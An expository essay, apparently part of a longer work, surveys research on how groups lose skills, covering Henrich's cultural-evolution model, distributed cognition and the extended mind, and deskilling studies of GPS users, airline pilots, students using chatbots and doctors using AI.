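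Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that people learn in two stages. Children learn the basics at home, and later copy someone outside the family if that person is clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but the researchers also reported that young men learned from great elephant hunters and respected healers. Khanty men in Siberia learn to make skis from their fathers and then adjust the design, partly by copying others.

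Henrich's original paper had allowed for this. He calculated that if people copy the best practitioner only some of the time and their parents the rest, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. His equation assumes that copying a parent loses no skill on average. If it loses as much as copying anyone else, the threshold rises, because only the learners who copy the best person keep the standard up. If half of all learners copy the best person, the group size needed in the example above roughly doubles, to about 3,350. Group size still matters in both cases, so the objection defeats the model only if hardly anybody learns from experts outside the family.

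Vaesen and colleagues also object that people need not abandon a skill when it declines. They imagine a community that used to catch 100 fish a day in its nets and, after an illness kills some of its members, catches only 90. In Henrich's account, it would go back to hand lines. But it now has fewer people to feed, so it could carry on with worse nets. It could also trade for food or spend longer practising. Henrich and colleagues reply that many tools do not get gradually worse. People who forget how to make bowstrings, for example, have no use for bows at all. Each side has picked a tool that suits its argument, since a badly knotted net still catches fish. Tools with one indispensable part are probably easier to lose altogether.

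### Counting people and counting tools

If group size matters, larger populations should generally have more elaborate tools. Vaesen's team found eight studies that had tested this against at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk. Only two supported it. One covered ten fishing and farming societies in Oceania, and the other covered 45 small farming and herding societies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also found that larger groups had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones, among 40 peoples who farmed or kept herds. Mark Collard had therefore published evidence for the effect before he helped to write the critique.

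*Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running short of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does. People who may go hungry if they miss a seal have good reason to make an elaborate harpoon, even if there are few of them.

In their reply, Henrich and colleagues said that the unfavourable studies had counted the wrong people. The model's N is the number of people who learn from one another, and a census of one language group leaves out the neighbours its members visit and copy. They also objected that some of the six negative results used much the same data, and that the list omitted eight relevant studies. The point about N is correct, and it was in the 2004 paper. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone who finds a small group with sophisticated tools can suppose that it had well-connected neighbours. To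 test the theory, researchers would have to measure a group's contacts before looking at its tools. Vaesen's team was not persuaded and responded in *Reply to Henrich et al.: the Tasmanian effect and other red herrings*.

Another weakness of the studies of farmers is that larger societies usually have more specialists, who could explain the better tools. By Henrich's formula, a village with one family of smiths should be bad at smithing, because very few people can teach it. Often it isn't, and Adam Smith's nail-making boys suggest that this is because people who do one job all day get far more practice, which probably reduces how much skill they lose when copying others. Specialisation may therefore let a society keep harder skills with fewer people practising each one.

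### Fishing nets and climbing knots

Unlike field researchers, experimenters can control who learns from whom. In a study published in 2013, Maxime Derex and three colleagues put players of a computer game into groups of two, four, eight or sixteen and showed them how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net. The arrowhead was simple but earned little. The net earned more but took many steps and was easy to get wrong. Over fifteen rounds, players could see how well the other members of their group had done and choose whom to copy. In larger groups, the designs deteriorated less and improved more often, and players were more likely to keep using both tools. Small groups tended to give up the net and draw only arrowheads.

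In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues reported two experiments that each ran for ten "generations" of participants. Each newcomer could learn from either one or five members of the previous generation. The first experiment began with beginners, who had to reproduce a picture in an image editor. Those with five teachers got steadily better over the generations, while those with one did not improve. In the second, the researchers trained the first generation to tie a set of climbing knots. Skill then declined over the generations, and faster among those with one teacher. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five teachers outperformed everyone with one.

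Muthukrishna's team varied the number of teachers each learner could see, so its result bears more directly on isolation than on population size. Both sets of results are good evidence that a group can get worse at something by losing access to skilled people, without its members becoming less intelligent. They are weak evidence of how many people a real skill requires. By Henrich's formula, a task that eight people can barely maintain has an α/β of only 2.7, so these games were far easier to pass on than the skill in the worked example.

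An earlier experiment by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found no effect of group size. Henrich and colleagues think the task was probably too easy. That would fit the model, since even a tiny group can keep an easy skill. But it is a convenient explanation unless someone has measured the task's difficulty independently.

Adrian Bell came closer to doing this in Tonga, where he estimated α and β from the work of women learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. He found that the spread of their results matched Henrich's lopsided curve better than a bell curve. Henrich and colleagues considered it quite plausible, given his estimates, that weavers would lose the technique if their teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had lost it once before, some time after Europeans arrived.

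### Deaths, isolation and giving up

An epidemic that kills experts does more damage to a group's skills than one that kills the same number of people at random. If ten people die at random in a group of 1,000 whose skills follow Henrich's curve, the skill of the best available teacher falls by only 0.01β on average. If the ten best die, it falls by about 2.9β, which is more than the group in the worked example would lose in five generations of slow decline. Small groups can lose even easy skills this way, because everyone who has a particular skill may be old or travel in the same boat. Once every expert has died, people whose own skill has gone rusty have no neighbour to ask for help.

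Isolation erodes skills more slowly than an epidemic does, and it should affect the hardest skills most. It also prevents people from recovering lost skills, because no visitors come to reteach them. The Polar Inuit may have suffered from both, since an epidemic would have done less lasting harm if other kayak builders had lived nearby.

Small groups can also lose a skill by chance. Henrich gives the example of ten adults, eight who make barbed spears and two who prefer plain ones. If the plain-spear makers happen to teach more of the next generation, and this repeats several times, nobody makes barbed spears any more, even though they work better. But difficult skills are no more likely than simple ones to be lost this way, and people could return to a simple one fairly easily.

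People who give up a tool because it is no longer worth the effort still know how to make and use it at first, unlike people who have lost the skill. One way to tell whether people gave up a tool by choice is to see what they do when someone offers it to them again. The Polar Inuit took up kayaks as soon as they had teachers, so they presumably hadn't chosen to go without them. Tasmanians, by contrast, refused to eat fish that Europeans had already caught, and seemed disgusted by it. Forgetting how to make fishing gear can't explain that refusal. They may have given up fish as a matter of taste or custom, or come to find it disgusting only after generations without it.

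A population can permanently lose a skill that it chose to stop using. People who switch to a more convenient method seldom keep practising the old one, and once the last people who knew it die, their descendants cannot simply change back. This is especially likely when nobody knew why the method worked, as may have been true of the students who improved the wheel in Lille. The Tongan weavers were fortunate that a museum had kept an old, tattered example of their lost technique. They started to reconstruct the method from it, helped by already being expert weavers.

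## Thinking shared among people and instruments

The tattered weaving in the Tongan museum preserved a technique that no living weaver remembered. Objects can also contribute to a task while people are doing it, as a chart does when sailors plot their position on it. Distributed cognition is thinking carried out by a system of people and instruments, no part of which does the whole task. Its best-known example comes from Edwin Hutchins, a civilian scientist for the US Navy. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins recalls that he went to sea to study how individuals think at work, and realised only after his first study period that the thinking was spread across a team.

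### A position fix on the *Palau*

On the open sea, one sailor usually navigates a naval ship alone. Near land the calculations can become too much for any individual, Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*, so a team takes over. Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, describes how this worked on the *Palau*, his pseudonym for a helicopter carrier, in San Diego harbour. A team of up to ten people fixed the ship's position about every three minutes:

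1. Two bearing takers stood on opposite sides of the ship. At a signal over the intercom, they aimed telescopic sights at three landmarks and read the direction of each from a scale.
2. They reported the numbers to a recorder on the bridge, who wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud.
3. The plotter set each number on a hoey, a tool like a protractor, and drew a line on the chart through the matching landmark.
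4. The three lines crossed at the ship's position. The team periodically compared this with readings from radar and other devices.

A single bearing places the ship only somewhere along a line. To the bearing taker it may be just three digits, and he can do his job without thinking about where the line runs. The plotter turns the digits back into directions without having to see the landmarks. He doesn't need trigonometry either, because he can find the ship's position by drawing the lines on a chart. The chart shows the positions of the landmarks, which surveyors measured long before the ship arrived.

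Two bearing lines are enough to fix a ship's position, and the third is a check. In practice the three lines form a small triangle, which grows if one bearing is wrong. For a landmark two nautical miles away, an error of one degree moves the line by about 65 metres. Seifert and Hutchins found that the teams made surprisingly many mistakes but caught nearly all of them. Sailors start with simple jobs such as taking bearings and move on to plotting later, so the plotter has usually done the bearing taker's job and can guess what went wrong.

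Because of this overlap, the senior navigators on the *Palau* understood the whole process, though no one on the bridge was aware of everything going on. By contrast, nobody has all the skills to make Leonard Read's pencil. But even a navigator working alone depends on a chart and compass that he probably couldn't make. Hutchins argues that a person using a tool has radically different cognitive properties from the same person without it.

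Charles Bazerman plausibly reads the book as showing that people do think in their heads, but that each of them has a much narrower problem to solve than the whole task would suggest. The bearing taker still has to recognise the right landmark, and somebody has to notice when a number makes no sense. The sociologist Bruno Latour, another contributor to the symposium, goes too far when he takes the book to show that cognition has nothing to do with minds or individuals.

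Instruments also change what a navigator needs to know. Traditional Micronesian navigators sail between islands without charts. They track the movement of nearby islands against the rising and setting stars, and imagine an island where there is no real one to use. Both they and the *Palau*'s crew can work out where they are, but a sailor who knows one method may be unable to use the other.

Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes how an important piece of navigational equipment failed as a large ship was entering harbour. After some chaos, the team settled into a new way of dividing up the work. Some changes were deliberate, but others came about as each person did what seemed necessary at his own post. Hutchins argues that the team had found its solution before any member understood it. The Lille students improved their wheel in a similar way, although the sailors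 already knew a good deal about navigation.

### Otto's notebook

Hutchins treated a whole team as a thinking system. In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers ask whether one person's mind could include things outside her body. They begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers say that a process we would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count as thinking when it happens on a screen.

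They then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her.
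2. Information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, wherever it happens to be.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and part of that belief was in his notebook.

Clark and Chalmers count the entries in Otto's notebook among his beliefs because he nearly always consults it when it is relevant, can get at it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this is necessary. They do not say the same of every book on a shelf, and they thought the internet would probably fail such tests for most people. Gertler, a philosopher who criticises the argument, considers the claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim about processes such as calculation.

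In "Defending the Bounds of Cognition" (in *The Extended Mind*, ed. Menary, 2010), Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can help a person think without being part of her mind. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a long sum, but the pencil isn't doing mathematics. They also argue that ink marks have meaning only because people give it to them, while thoughts have meaning in their own right.

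Defenders of Clark and Chalmers can reply that a single brain cell doesn't do mathematics either, and that the notebook qualifies because of its role in a larger system, not merely because it is connected to Otto. Clark and Chalmers also try to show that the obvious differences between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory are shallow. Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could also lose access to her memories if she got drunk or suffered a brain injury. Otto has to look at his notes, but a person who saw her own memories displayed before her eyes, like the robot in the *Terminator* films, would still be remembering.

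Whether the reply works depends on how much detail we use to describe the role. Otto's notebook and Inga's memory both store the museum's address, and each is used to get to 53rd Street. But if Inga hears that the museum has moved, she may change her plans for lunch nearby without trying to, whereas Otto has to find every entry that mentions the museum. Clark and Chalmers prefer the broader description because it explains both walks in the same simple way. They say that "belief" ought to cover Otto's case regardless of ordinary usage, so the dispute is partly about which concept is more useful.

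Suppose Otto loses the notebook on the way. Clark and Chalmers would say that he has lost some of his beliefs, and that taking the notebook might be as serious as interfering with his person. Adams and Aizawa could say that he has lost a tool, and that his illness had long since taken away his ability to remember. Both sides would agree that he can't find the museum, though he can still walk, read and use a notebook. If a friend has a photocopy, Otto can set off again at once. No one could restore Inga's memory so easily after a stroke. Otto has therefore lost an ability he had with the notebook, whether or not the notebook was part of his mind.

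Clark and Chalmers also consider the view that real thinking is only what a person can do anywhere, without equipment. They accept that this portable core is interesting in its own right, but say that reliable access to a tool is enough for its use to count as thinking, since brains also fail during sleep or drunkenness. This answer is reasonable, but less comforting to somebody who relies on the tool. Strokes usually affect one person at a time, while a power cut can disable a whole city's computers at once, leaving nobody nearby to help.

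### Deferring to experts

Otto wrote his own notes, but most people also rely on facts that somebody else established and that they could not check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gives the example of his own belief that smoking causes lung cancer, which he held without ever having examined the evidence. He argues that such beliefs can be rational and that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

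Suppose a patient has good reason to believe that her doctor has studied a disease thoroughly. She hasn't studied it, may lack the training to do so, and might not understand the evidence if she saw it. Her own conclusion is then more likely to be wrong than the doctor's, so she should accept the doctor's if she wants the truth. She could become well informed about a few subjects, but not about everything she believes. If she insisted on judging every question herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

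Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. Preparing the equipment and collecting the data took perhaps 100 person-years. One group spent about 60 more on roughly a third of the analysis, so the whole experiment took about 280 if the other groups worked at the same rate. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number. Hardwig concludes that either people can know such results without having the evidence themselves, or only the community knows them.

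One objection is that the patient still has to judge which doctor to trust. Hardwig grants that she can expose only the more obvious quacks. She can ask other doctors about hers, but then she is relying on them too. She may reasonably discount an expert who is biased or lying. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgement or admit that her choice has no rational basis. Hardwig adds that even if she picks a lesser expert, the expert's opinion will be better than her own.

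This last claim is true only in fields where study leads to reliable answers. A patient who doubted her physician in 1700 could have asked several others, and they might all have recommended bleeding. Hardwig partly allows for this, since he says that experts are less likely to be wrong where sustained inquiry works, but the patient needs evidence that it does. She can easily tell whether a plumber has stopped a leak, but she can't tell from her own experience whether a pill will prevent a disease thirty years later, just as a manioc cook can't taste the remaining cyanide.

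Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, notes a tension between wanting the truth, which usually means asking someone better informed, and the idea that a healthy intellectual life includes working some things out alone. Experts have a further reason to think independently. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, defends doing so as an ideal for experts within their own fields. A patient can safely rely on a doctor's conclusion only because someone has examined the evidence independently. If ten doctors have each done so and agree, their agreement gives the patient much stronger evidence than if nine had copied the tenth.

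### Zippers and search engines

People who rely on others also need to know where their own understanding ends. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested whether people know this about everyday devices such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

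Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general boastfulness cannot be the whole explanation. One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how radio waves carry sound. Some people who gave high first ratings may therefore have been accurately rating how well they could use the device.

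Later experiments reproduced the fall in ratings but cast doubt on the usual explanation, that people discover gaps in their understanding of the thing they try to explain. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2022) reports three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing, such as a zipper, also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things, such as how snow forms. People can't have discovered gaps in their knowledge of snow by explaining zippers. The exercise may have made them more modest in general, or stricter about what counts as understanding.

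In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments on whether the internet makes the illusion worse. The first had 202 participants, according to Refinery29's *This Is How Google Tricks You Into Feeling Like A Genius* (2015). Some looked up explanations online, while others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on subjects unrelated to those searches, and the people who had searched rated themselves higher.

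The remaining experiments tested other explanations. The difference persisted when both groups spent the same time on the same material, and even when the searches turned up no answer. It was not explained by participants thinking they could use the internet to answer the later questions. Searchers also expected their brains to be more active while answering than the other group did. Fisher's team concluded that people mistake information they can reach online for knowledge in their heads.

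*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments that replicated the main result. People who searched for explanations were more confident than people who read the same explanations without searching. But ratings alone can't show which group judged itself correctly, since the people who did not search might have underestimated themselves.

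The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports a separate set of studies in which people who had taken a test with Google's help expected to do better on a second test without it than people who had not used Google. They did no better. A person may reasonably count the internet as part of what she knows while she is online, but these participants also counted it when predicting how they would do offline.

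### With the tool, without it, and replacing it

The question of whether someone can do a task is ambiguous when she normally uses a tool for it. It could mean whether she can do the task with the tool, whether she can do it without the tool, or whether she can replace the tool if it fails. People often have one of these abilities but lack another. Thomas Thwaites could make toast with a toaster from a shop, and presumably over a fire, but the toaster he built himself lasted five seconds. Eva Saxl needed insulin to live, so her survival depended on being able to replace her supply.

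Replacing a tool can mean buying another, repairing it, finding a substitute or making a new one from raw materials. Otto can buy a blank notebook, but he needs other people to tell him what was in the old one. The navigation team that lost its equipment in the harbour found a substitute by reorganising its work. A group can also do things that none of its members could do alone. A city, for example, may be able to replace a broken water pump even if no resident could make one alone.

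People who rate their own abilities easily confuse these, as the Google users did. Experiments that take a tool away measure what people can do without it, but not whether they could repair it or find a substitute.

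## What people lose when a tool does the work

Suppose three drivers lose their satellite navigation on the way to a hotel, and none of them gets there. The first never learned to read a map. The second was once good at it but hasn't tried for ten years. The third could find the way but would rather wait in a lay-by until the signal comes back. The first two drivers are examples of deskilling. The third still has the skill, so lessons wouldn't help him.

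People who do badly when a tool is taken away may never have learned the skill, may have lost it, or may not be trying, and their scores on that test alone can't show which. To detect skills that people never learned, researchers can give the tool to some beginners at random, withhold it from the rest, and test everyone without it. To detect decay, they have to test the same people before and after a long period with the tool, and compare them with similar people who kept practising. To find out whether people have a skill but aren't using it, researchers can pay for correct answers, since someone who does much better when offered ten pounds already had most of the skill.

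### Drivers and hunters with GPS

People who follow GPS directions along a route learn less about it than people who use a map. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) examined whether years of using GPS also weaken the ability to learn new places. The study tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and estimated from interviews how many hours each had used GPS.

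In one test, the drivers explored a virtual maze surrounded by landmarks. Its twelve paths came in pairs, and the drivers had to learn which path in each pair led to an object. Dahmani and Bohbot then paired the paths differently. Drivers who had learned that an object lay a little to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but those who had learned to go left when they saw the pyramids might take the wrong path.

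Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first trial after the change. They also drew poorer maps of a second maze and noticed fewer of its landmarks. These correlations ranged from −0.22 to −0.26, so GPS experience accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the differences between drivers. It had no clear relation to how quickly they learned either maze.

A single round of tests can't show that GPS use makes spatial memory worse, because people with poor spatial memory may use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot thought this unlikely, since heavy users did not rate their sense of direction any lower. But the drivers judged their own ability poorly, and those who rated themselves higher did worse after the paths changed.

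Thirteen of the drivers returned for retesting about three years later. Those who had used GPS most between the tests had declined more on some measures, including map drawing, but not on their overall score for the re-paired paths. Retesting the same people is the right way to look for decline, but thirteen is a very small sample, and the drivers chose how much to use GPS. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) noted that there was still little research on how GPS use relates to navigating without it.

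In Igloolik, an Inuit community in Arctic Canada, the problem is mainly that young people never learned to navigate as older hunters do. *From map to horizon; from trail to journey* (Aporta, 2005) explains that trails there disappear when the snow and ice melt, but hunters remember the routes and break the same trails again each year. They describe a route by its place names, the look of the horizon and the direction of the wind. In 1990 an experienced hunter, Mark Ijjangiaq, named the lakes on the way to Naujaat in order, although he had not made the trip for many years. By the early 2000s, searchers increasingly had to look for younger travellers who could not tell older hunters over the radio where they were.

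GPS is only part of the explanation. Elders used to teach these skills on slow dog-sled journeys, and they now have fewer chances to do so. Schools teach geography from maps and cover little local knowledge. But GPS does let people travel without the old skills, until the unit breaks or freezes. Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* quotes Aporta and Eric Higgs, who write that the receiver's answer "required no involvement of the traveler with the environment".

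Aporta and local elders were trying to teach young people the place names, which taking away their GPS units would not do. Their CD-ROM for the high school combined recorded descriptions of journeys with maps and photographs of the horizon. GPS had let young people skip these lessons, but it also helped preserve their content, because Aporta had used it to record some of the trails.

### Pilots without the autopilot

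Airline pilots learn to fly by hand before they spend years supervising computers, so they are good subjects for studying how skills decay. In a 1971 experiment, pilots trained to proficiency, stopped flying for four months and were then tested again. They could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising faults. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, cites a review of 53 studies that found a similar pattern in other skills. People lost little immediately after training, but after a year without practice their performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take an average performer down to roughly the bottom tenth of the original group. Mental skills decayed faster than physical ones.

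Pilots who use automation still fly, and watching a computer navigate might be enough practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. Only two ever practised flying without either the autopilot or the flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, but the pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand.

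The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They could still operate the old radio equipment, but their serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart and work out what to do next.

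The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the failure warnings. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so some may always have been bad at diagnosing faults. Pilots who reported practising such failures at their airline did no better. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. They may have forgotten how to keep track of the flight, or just got out of the habit. A pilot who has lost the habit might recover it within minutes in a real emergency, but that may be too late if the aircraft is about to stall.

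Hand-flying skills decline too, at least when researchers measure them finely enough. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, long-haul pilots flew a landing approach by hand less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. But long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they would get little practice at landing even without an autopilot.

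Gillen (2010) tested 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for a US airline certificate on all five, although they believed they were still highly skilled. They may have few chances to learn otherwise. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* attributes declining skill partly to restrictive company policies and to pilots' fear that monitoring software will flag their mistakes.

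### Students who lost their chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots prevent students from learning. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, some practised maths problems with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints prepared with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer.

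During practice, students using GPT Base, an unrestricted chatbot, scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those using GPT Tutor, a guided tutor, scored 127% higher. On a later exam without any help, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the textbook group. Because the tools were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the unrestricted chatbot caused students to learn less. The GPT Tutor students scored about the same as the textbook group on the exam, so the guided tutor avoided most of the harm, but its advantage in practice did not carry over.

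The students were working on material from that term's course, so the result shows that they failed to learn it rather than that they lost an old skill. The exams came soon after practice, but a later trial by André Barcaui found that undergraduates who had used ChatGPT in their coursework remembered less of the material when he tested them later, so the harm may last in some cases.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults tasks that most of them already knew how to do. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. Some participants had an AI assistant beside the problems and could get the right answer by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone had to do three more problems alone.

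| Last three problems, without AI | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

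Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, so some skipped problems they could have solved. But skipping doesn't explain the whole gap. Among the problems people attempted, the AI group got about 71% right in the first experiment and the control group about 83%, and the other experiments show smaller differences in the same direction. People can also try less hard without pressing "skip", and paying for correct answers would have shown how much of the gap was due to effort.

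The control group probably improved by practising on the earlier problems, while many AI users did not get that practice. Ten minutes is far too short for an adult to forget fractions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels harder than before. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, and the people who wanted hints may have been more interested in the task.

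### Doctors and support agents

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who were already experienced in colonoscopy when the clinics introduced an AI system that highlighted possible growths on the screen. The study looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

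A fall of six percentage points matters because a missed adenoma may become a cancer. The study also made a before-and-after comparison, which the GPS and pilot studies mostly lack. But it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost any skill. They may have got used to waiting for the system to point things out, and looked less carefully when it was off. If so, a reminder might help more than retraining.

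Other workers seem to have learned from their AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received suggested replies while chatting with customers. The system was trained on the company's past conversations, including those of its best agents. During outages, agents who had used the system still handled chats faster than before they got it. The improvement was larger for agents who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions closely. They had probably picked up good answers by reading and sending them.

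Most workplace studies do not test how people perform once the tool is taken away. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, found that an AI assistant raised customer ratings most for the worst-rated customer service agents and lowered them for the best-rated. It left long-term learning and deskilling to future research. A weak agent who improves may be learning from the assistant or just forwarding its replies, and her ratings won't show which until the assistant breaks down and she has to work without it.

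Krakauer suggests that people learn from a tool when they can rebuild much of its working in their own heads. He calls such tools transparent. Experts with an abacus can eventually calculate on an imaginary one, and someone who studies a map can remember the layout of a town. Satellite navigation doesn't show how it chose the route, so its users have little to copy. Suggested replies fit this idea fairly well, because a support agent sees a complete example of what a good agent would write. But Krakauer rated the tools' transparency by judgement. The same chatbot can also give either a bare answer to a fraction problem or a worked hint, so how people use a tool probably matters at least as much as what the tool is.

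### Whether reasoning itself declines

None of these studies shows that a tool lastingly weakened anyone's ability to reason. The Turkish students failed to learn particular topics, and the Polish doctors missed particular growths. The evidence on pilots comes closest to showing such a loss, since diagnosing a faulty instrument takes reasoning. But it also takes knowledge of how the instruments work and the habit of checking them, and nobody tested whether the pilots had become worse at solving problems outside the cockpit. The modern evidence doesn't support Adam Smith's much broader claim about his pin-makers.

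To detect such a loss, researchers would have to assign people at random to use AI heavily or lightly for months or years. They would test everyone's reasoning beforehand, and again some weeks after taking the AI away. The test problems should be unfamiliar, and everyone should receive the facts they need and a good reason to try. Researchers should then let people practise for a while and test them again, because someone who quickly returns to her old level was mostly out of practice.

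Such a study would be expensive, and it is getting harder to find people for a control group because more than a billion people already use AI. In *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that AI researchers have also shown little interest. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on risks to users' thinking or mental health and none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss some papers, and psychologists and doctors publish elsewhere. The paper also refers to cognitive decline, but experiments that lasted an hour or less can't support that claim.

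### When a population cannot easily go back

Even if each person could relearn a skill, a whole population might not return to using it. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models how this could happen. Its main variables are:

- *s*, a person's skill, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the value of her work without AI
- *b*, the value of work with AI, which is the same whoever uses it
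- *x*, the share of people who use AI
- λ<sub>H</sub> and λ<sub>A</sub>, the rates at which skill grows through unaided work and erodes through using AI
- λ<sub>R</sub>, how often people reconsider whether to use AI

A person's skill, *s*, grows at the rate λ<sub>H</sub>(1 − *s*) while she works unaided and declines at the rate λ<sub>A</sub>*s* while she uses AI. When she reconsiders whether to use AI, she looks at another person chosen at random. If he has made the opposite choice, she may copy him, and is more likely to if his work is worth more than hers, but she doesn't consider how well she would do if she switched.

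In a population of experts, everyone's unaided work is worth 1, so AI spreads only if *b* is greater than 1. Returning to unaided work is much harder. Suppose everybody uses AI and has lost the skill, and one woman stops using it. Her work is worthless at first and improves with practice, but she may give up and return to AI at any time. Unaided work spreads only if people who stop using AI each persuade, on average, more than one other person to stop before returning to it themselves. Lambiotte shows that this requires the average value of her work while she holds out to exceed *b*.

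Suppose people reconsider whether to use AI about once a week, and their skills take about five weeks to adjust. With the strength of imitation that Lambiotte uses, experts would take up AI only once it did better work than they did, but after losing their skills they would keep using it until its work was worth less than 0.32 of an expert's. If AI's work is worth 0.6 of an expert's (*b* = 0.6), everyone would eventually be better off working unaided, but hardly anyone who tries it continues long enough for their results to make others want to copy them.

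If people copy one another almost regardless of results, the threshold is ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is 2λ<sub>H</sub>/λ<sub>R</sub>. With the same weekly figures, ρ is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.29. Faster relearning or a greater reluctance to switch raises the threshold, because people who stop using AI then regain more skill before they switch back. With the usual strength of imitation, doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49.

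How fast skills erode does not affect this threshold, because in this case everybody has already lost them. In a mixed population, however, faster erosion lowers the share of AI users at which the population tips into dependence. When *b* is 0.6, that share falls from 71% to 48% if skills erode four times as fast.

Who still has the skill also matters. Lambiotte simulated populations that started with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Some of these populations returned to unaided work, while in others everyone ended up using AI. Skill among people who worked unaided affected the outcome about three times as much as skill among AI users, because others could see its results and it wasn't fading.

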